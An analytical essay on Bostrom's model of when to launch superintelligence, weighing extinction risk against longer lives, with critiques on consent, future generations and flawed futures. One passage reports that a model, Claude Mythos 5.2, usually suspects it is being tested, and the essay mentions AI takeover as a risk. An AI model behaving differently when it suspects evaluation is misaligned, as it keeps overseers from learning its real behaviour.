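The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

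If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after the launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if x is below 97%. Scott Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the danger at 95–99%, a range that includes 97%.

The threshold is much lower if superintelligence helps less. If it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, launching lengthens the average life only when the risk is below 33%. If people lived to 150, as Amodei hopes, the average person would have nearly 120 years left, and the threshold would be about 66%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the risk at about 50%. At that risk, launching would lengthen the average life if survivors had 1,400 years left, but shorten it if they had only 60. The result therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence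 could stop ageing, and nobody has much evidence about that.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let m0 be the share of people who die each year before the launch, and m1 the share who die each year after a successful one. If the yearly death rate stays at m, people live for another 1/m years on average, so a rate of 2.5% gives 40 years. Let q0 and q1 be the weights for how good a year of life is before and after, so that a year with a weight of 2 counts as much as two years with a weight of 1.

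Without a launch, the average person can expect life worth q0/m0. With one, they can expect (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when the second amount is larger, which happens when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life is equally good before and after, the weights cancel. The formula then gives 1 − 0.000714/0.025, or 97%, as before.

### A longer life with less purpose

In all of Bostrom's examples, life after superintelligence is at least as good as life now. People who fear a world where nobody needs them might disagree, and a lower q1 in his formula can represent their doubt. The table includes lower values of q1. It also shows the thresholds if people care less about the distant future, so that each year counts for 3% less than the year before. Bostrom gives the undiscounted thresholds for a life as good as now and one twice as good. The others were calculated from his formulas.

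| Life after superintelligence | 1,400 years | 60 years | 1,400 years, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as good as now | 98.6% | 66.7% | 72% |
| As good as now | 97.1% | 33.3% | 44% |
| Half as good as now | 94.3% | Never worth it | Never worth it |

Without discounting, doubts about meaning hardly affect the result if people gain 1,400 years. Even if life were half as good, that many years would justify a 94% risk of catastrophe. The doubts decide the result when the gain is small. If people could live 60 more years instead of 40, but at half the quality, those 60 years would be worth only 30 of today's years, which is less than the 40 they already have.

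Discounting makes those doubts decisive again, even for the very long life. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count for about 33 and 40 years count for about 18. Half of 33 is less than 18, so halving the value of the long life means launching isn't worth it even if it is perfectly safe. Few people would say they value a year of their own life less just because it comes later, but many act as if they do, for example when they put off saving for a pension.

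A single quality weight also assumes that the nine-hundredth year is as good as the first. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. The extra centuries would then be worth almost nothing, and people should take hardly any risk for them unless life also became much better. He replies that people think this way because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

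That study shows that very old people want to go on living even in poor health, but not whether anyone would still find life worthwhile after eight centuries in which machines did everything useful. The contentment of retired people suggests that "half as good" is too pessimistic for the first few decades, but nobody has experienced the centuries that would follow.

### How long to wait

In practice, developers can launch later instead of today or never. Alignment research may lower the risk during the delay, but people die while they wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two.

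In that case the first year of waiting is clearly worth it, because it lowers the risk by five percentage points while 2.5% of people die. After 9.4 years, the risk is just under 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by less than two points, and about 2.5% of the people still alive would die before the launch, so 9.4 years is the best time to launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% | Risk starts at 50%, 3% discount |
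|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept. If there is almost no progress, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Discounting changes the results most when progress is slow. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 0.1% a year, it changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 142 years. Everyone now alive would probably be dead by then, so for them this is the same as never launching.

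Safety researchers have plenty of useful work in this model, because reducing the risk before launch adds years to people's lives on average. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years. With launch at the best time, Bostrom's formula gives about 910 more years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 1,230 if it falls by 50% a year.

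But the model overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come towards the end of that time. With a death rate of 1%, which is closer to the truth for the next couple of decades, the same formula gives a wait of about 17 years instead of 9.4.

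People would also lose less by waiting if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a commenter complained about this in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that weaker AI might speed it up.

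In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work goes fastest after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, because they can study the system itself. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then be ready to pause before they deploy it.

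The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess. A real system is easier to study than an imagined one, but researchers will learn less from it if it usually suspects that it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 does.

### Consent and what people want

A heart patient can refuse a risky operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. People also have different amounts to lose. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says the old, sick and poor should generally want an earlier launch. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner.

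In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who ranks Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views of AI, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of a solid majority. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but the assumptions in Bostrom's model about people's appetite for risk look odd.

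Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die immediately. In some versions of the model, he therefore makes each extra year count for a little less than the one before, using a curve that economists have fitted to people's choices about health. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip for a doubled lifespan but accept it for a tripled one. Yet few healthy people with 40 years left would probably risk them on a coin flip to get 120.

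In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that the surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can still work out the odds to help them choose. This is fair, but it leaves open who makes the decision when it affects eight billion people. A company that launched a superintelligence without asking them would be deciding for all of them.

### People who don't exist yet

Scheffler's infertile world is no worse than ours by Bostrom's measure, because everyone in it lives just as long, yet most people would call it a catastrophe. Several forum commenters similarly objected that the model ignores existing people's concern for the future of humanity. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents'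 sake. A wish for humanity to continue can't cancel out in this way, because it gives people of every age a reason to be careful.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results substantially. One commenter reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

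The same commenter pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a certainty of killing 97% of people. Hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the 97% chance of killing everyone seems worse if future people matter, because it probably leaves nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance. He also said that a lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which many people would find unfair in itself. These differences are real, but they do little to justify gambling with extinction, since whoever launched the system would know the odds.

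Bostrom said in the same discussion that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He sees it as one of several theories that each get some weight in a "moral parliament". In earlier papers he worked out what follows from counting all future people, which favours long delays if they make extinction less likely. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true of their budgets, but a government that neglects future generations may still be unwilling to risk human extinction.

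### How people might use the result

Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper as permission to race. A forum commenter predicted the same, and Bostrom called this plausible, adding that he has never been good at staying "on message". Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, since he can always say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom also wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on the basis of the simple model would risk being highly misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. But his paper lists those figures under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

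The paper says it doesn't support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do harm. A pause might come too early, push research into secret military projects or harden into a permanent ban. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely they are.

Bostrom's slogan can also be used without his caveats. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, argues that a pause would probably dry up investment and that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. That claim is much broader than Bostrom's, which is only about the lifespans of people now alive.

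### Futures that fall short

In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. In his "Better Futures" essays (2025), William MacAskill argues that survival doesn't make a near-best future likely. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future will be if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, but the future would then reach only a tenth of its potential value, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80%.

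MacAskill thinks the future could easily fall short because it has to go right in many ways at once. People in slave-owning societies often saw nothing badly wrong with their society, and a rich future society might likewise mistreat digital minds without noticing. A small group might seize power, or early decisions might become impossible to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists ten "grand challenges", and AI takeover is only one of them, so on this view someone who is sure that AI won't kill anybody still has a great deal to work on.

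The argument is less persuasive to anyone with a more modest idea of success. If a world where everyone is healthy, free and comfortable is already close to the best, then humanity doesn't need to hit a narrow target. MacAskill's figure is low because he thinks the future could be far better than that, which is hard to judge now.

But Bostrom's model also leaves out outcomes that would matter to people who care only about their own lives. The owners of the technology might keep the treatments for themselves, and most people would then have taken the risk for nothing. Or a dictator with an obedient superintelligence might keep people alive in misery. Bostrom's formula requires the quality of life to be positive, so it can't represent that case. Very long lives make it much worse, because inescapable misery could last 1,400 years, just as a good life could. If the two outcomes were equally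 likely, and the misery were as bad as the good life was good, they would cancel out, and launching wouldn't be worth it even with no risk of extinction.
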